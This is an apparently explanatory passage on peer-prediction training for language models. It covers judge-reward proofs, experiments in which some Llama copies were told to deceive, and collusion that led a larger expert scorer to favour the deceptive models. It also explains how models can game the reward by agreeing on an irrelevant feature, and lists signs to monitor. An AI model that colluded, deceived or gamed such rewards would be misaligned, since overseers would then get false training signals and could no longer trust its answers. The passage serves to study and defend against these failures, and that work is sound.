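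Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's expected reward is highest when it reports its own judgement, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the questions are of a similar kind, that each judge uses the same strategy on all of them, and that the judges' reports are independent given the correct answer. Two models that report the same irrelevant feature violate the last assumption, because their reports match even among questions with the same correct answer.

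The theorem also concerns honesty rather than accuracy, so a judge that sincerely believes a wrong answer maximises its reward by reporting it. A judge that reverses all its reports earns as much as an honest one, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. This is part of why it matters that judges start out truthful. The method assumes that they start close to truthful and stay that way.

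In the experiments, three judges with about seven billion parameters each adjusted their reports over ten rounds, while their weights stayed fixed. Their majority scored 70.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.7 percent for the best judge alone. But better incentives can't give the judges knowledge they lack, and on GPQA the majority scored only 22.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

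Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored full written responses instead. A small language model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read receives

score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading one answer raises the other's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is about −0.7. When every model always gives the same answer, an expert that has learned this can predict it without reading another answer, so every score is zero.

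Qiu and colleagues' main experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters. They first fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter judge rate the answers directly. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model. The experiment is evidence that peer prediction can restore honest answers, but not that it can teach a model to solve new problems.

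The proof behind this method assumes either that all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, or that the pool of models and experts is large and varied. It covers only the case where one model changes its behaviour while the others stay honest, so it doesn't apply to collusion. When two or three of the four models were told to deceive, an expert with seven billion parameters gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A 360-million-parameter expert still favoured honest answers when half the models were deceptive. Since a larger expert can be worse, Qiu and colleagues recommend comparing experts on a small set of questions with known answers.

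### Starting competence and known answers

Reporting an irrelevant feature is rewarded only if the other model reports it too. If one model tries to answer the question and the other reports the feature, they match half the time, as often as they would on different questions, so both score zero. If the other model tries to answer, a model scores higher by trying to answer too.

Now suppose the partner reports the feature on a random share x of questions and tries to answer the rest. If the models are right 90 percent of the time, reporting the feature scores 0.5x and trying to answer scores 0.32(1 − x), so reporting the feature scores higher once x exceeds 39 percent. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, trying to answer scores at most 0.02, and the threshold falls to about 4 percent. Training is therefore much less likely to produce empty agreement if the models are competent from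 the start.

Questions with known answers can also lower the reward for reporting the feature, even if both models report it. Suppose the reward on these questions is a model's accuracy minus 0.5. Models that are right 90 percent of the time get 0.4, and models that report the feature get 0. If all questions count equally, trying to answer gets a higher total reward when at least 31 percent of the answers are known. If only 5 percent are known, each of those questions would need about nine times the weight of a question with an unknown answer.

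This works only if the models can't tell which questions have known answers. Otherwise, they could answer those properly and report the feature on the rest. Chen et al. and Qiu et al. used known answers to measure accuracy, not to reward the models, so their experiments do not test this approach.

### Signs to monitor during training

A developer should set aside some questions with known answers before training and test the model on them regularly. The developer can also check for other warning signs without knowing the correct answers.

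| Sign | What it may mean | Needs known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Training is reinforcing wrong majorities | Yes |
| Many individual questions get worse while the average improves | Gains on some questions are hiding losses on others | Yes |
| Majority answers stop changing between rounds | The model is settling on its answers, right or wrong | No |
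| Two models match more often on different questions | Both are moving towards the same answer regardless of the question | No |
| Changing an irrelevant detail changes the answer | The model is responding to that detail | No |
| The verifier writes much less or rejects nearly everything | The verifier has stopped checking | No |

Lin and colleagues found that majority answers stopped changing before accuracy visibly fell, so a halt in these changes is a useful early warning. Majority answers also stop changing when a model settles on correct answers, so the halt is a reason to run a test rather than to stop training. The most useful questions to check by hand are those on which the model's samples used to be split among several answers and now mostly give one.

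The developer should also save copies of the model throughout training. If accuracy on the reserved questions falls, returning to an earlier copy is safer than continuing to train, because correct answers that have disappeared from the samples rarely come back.
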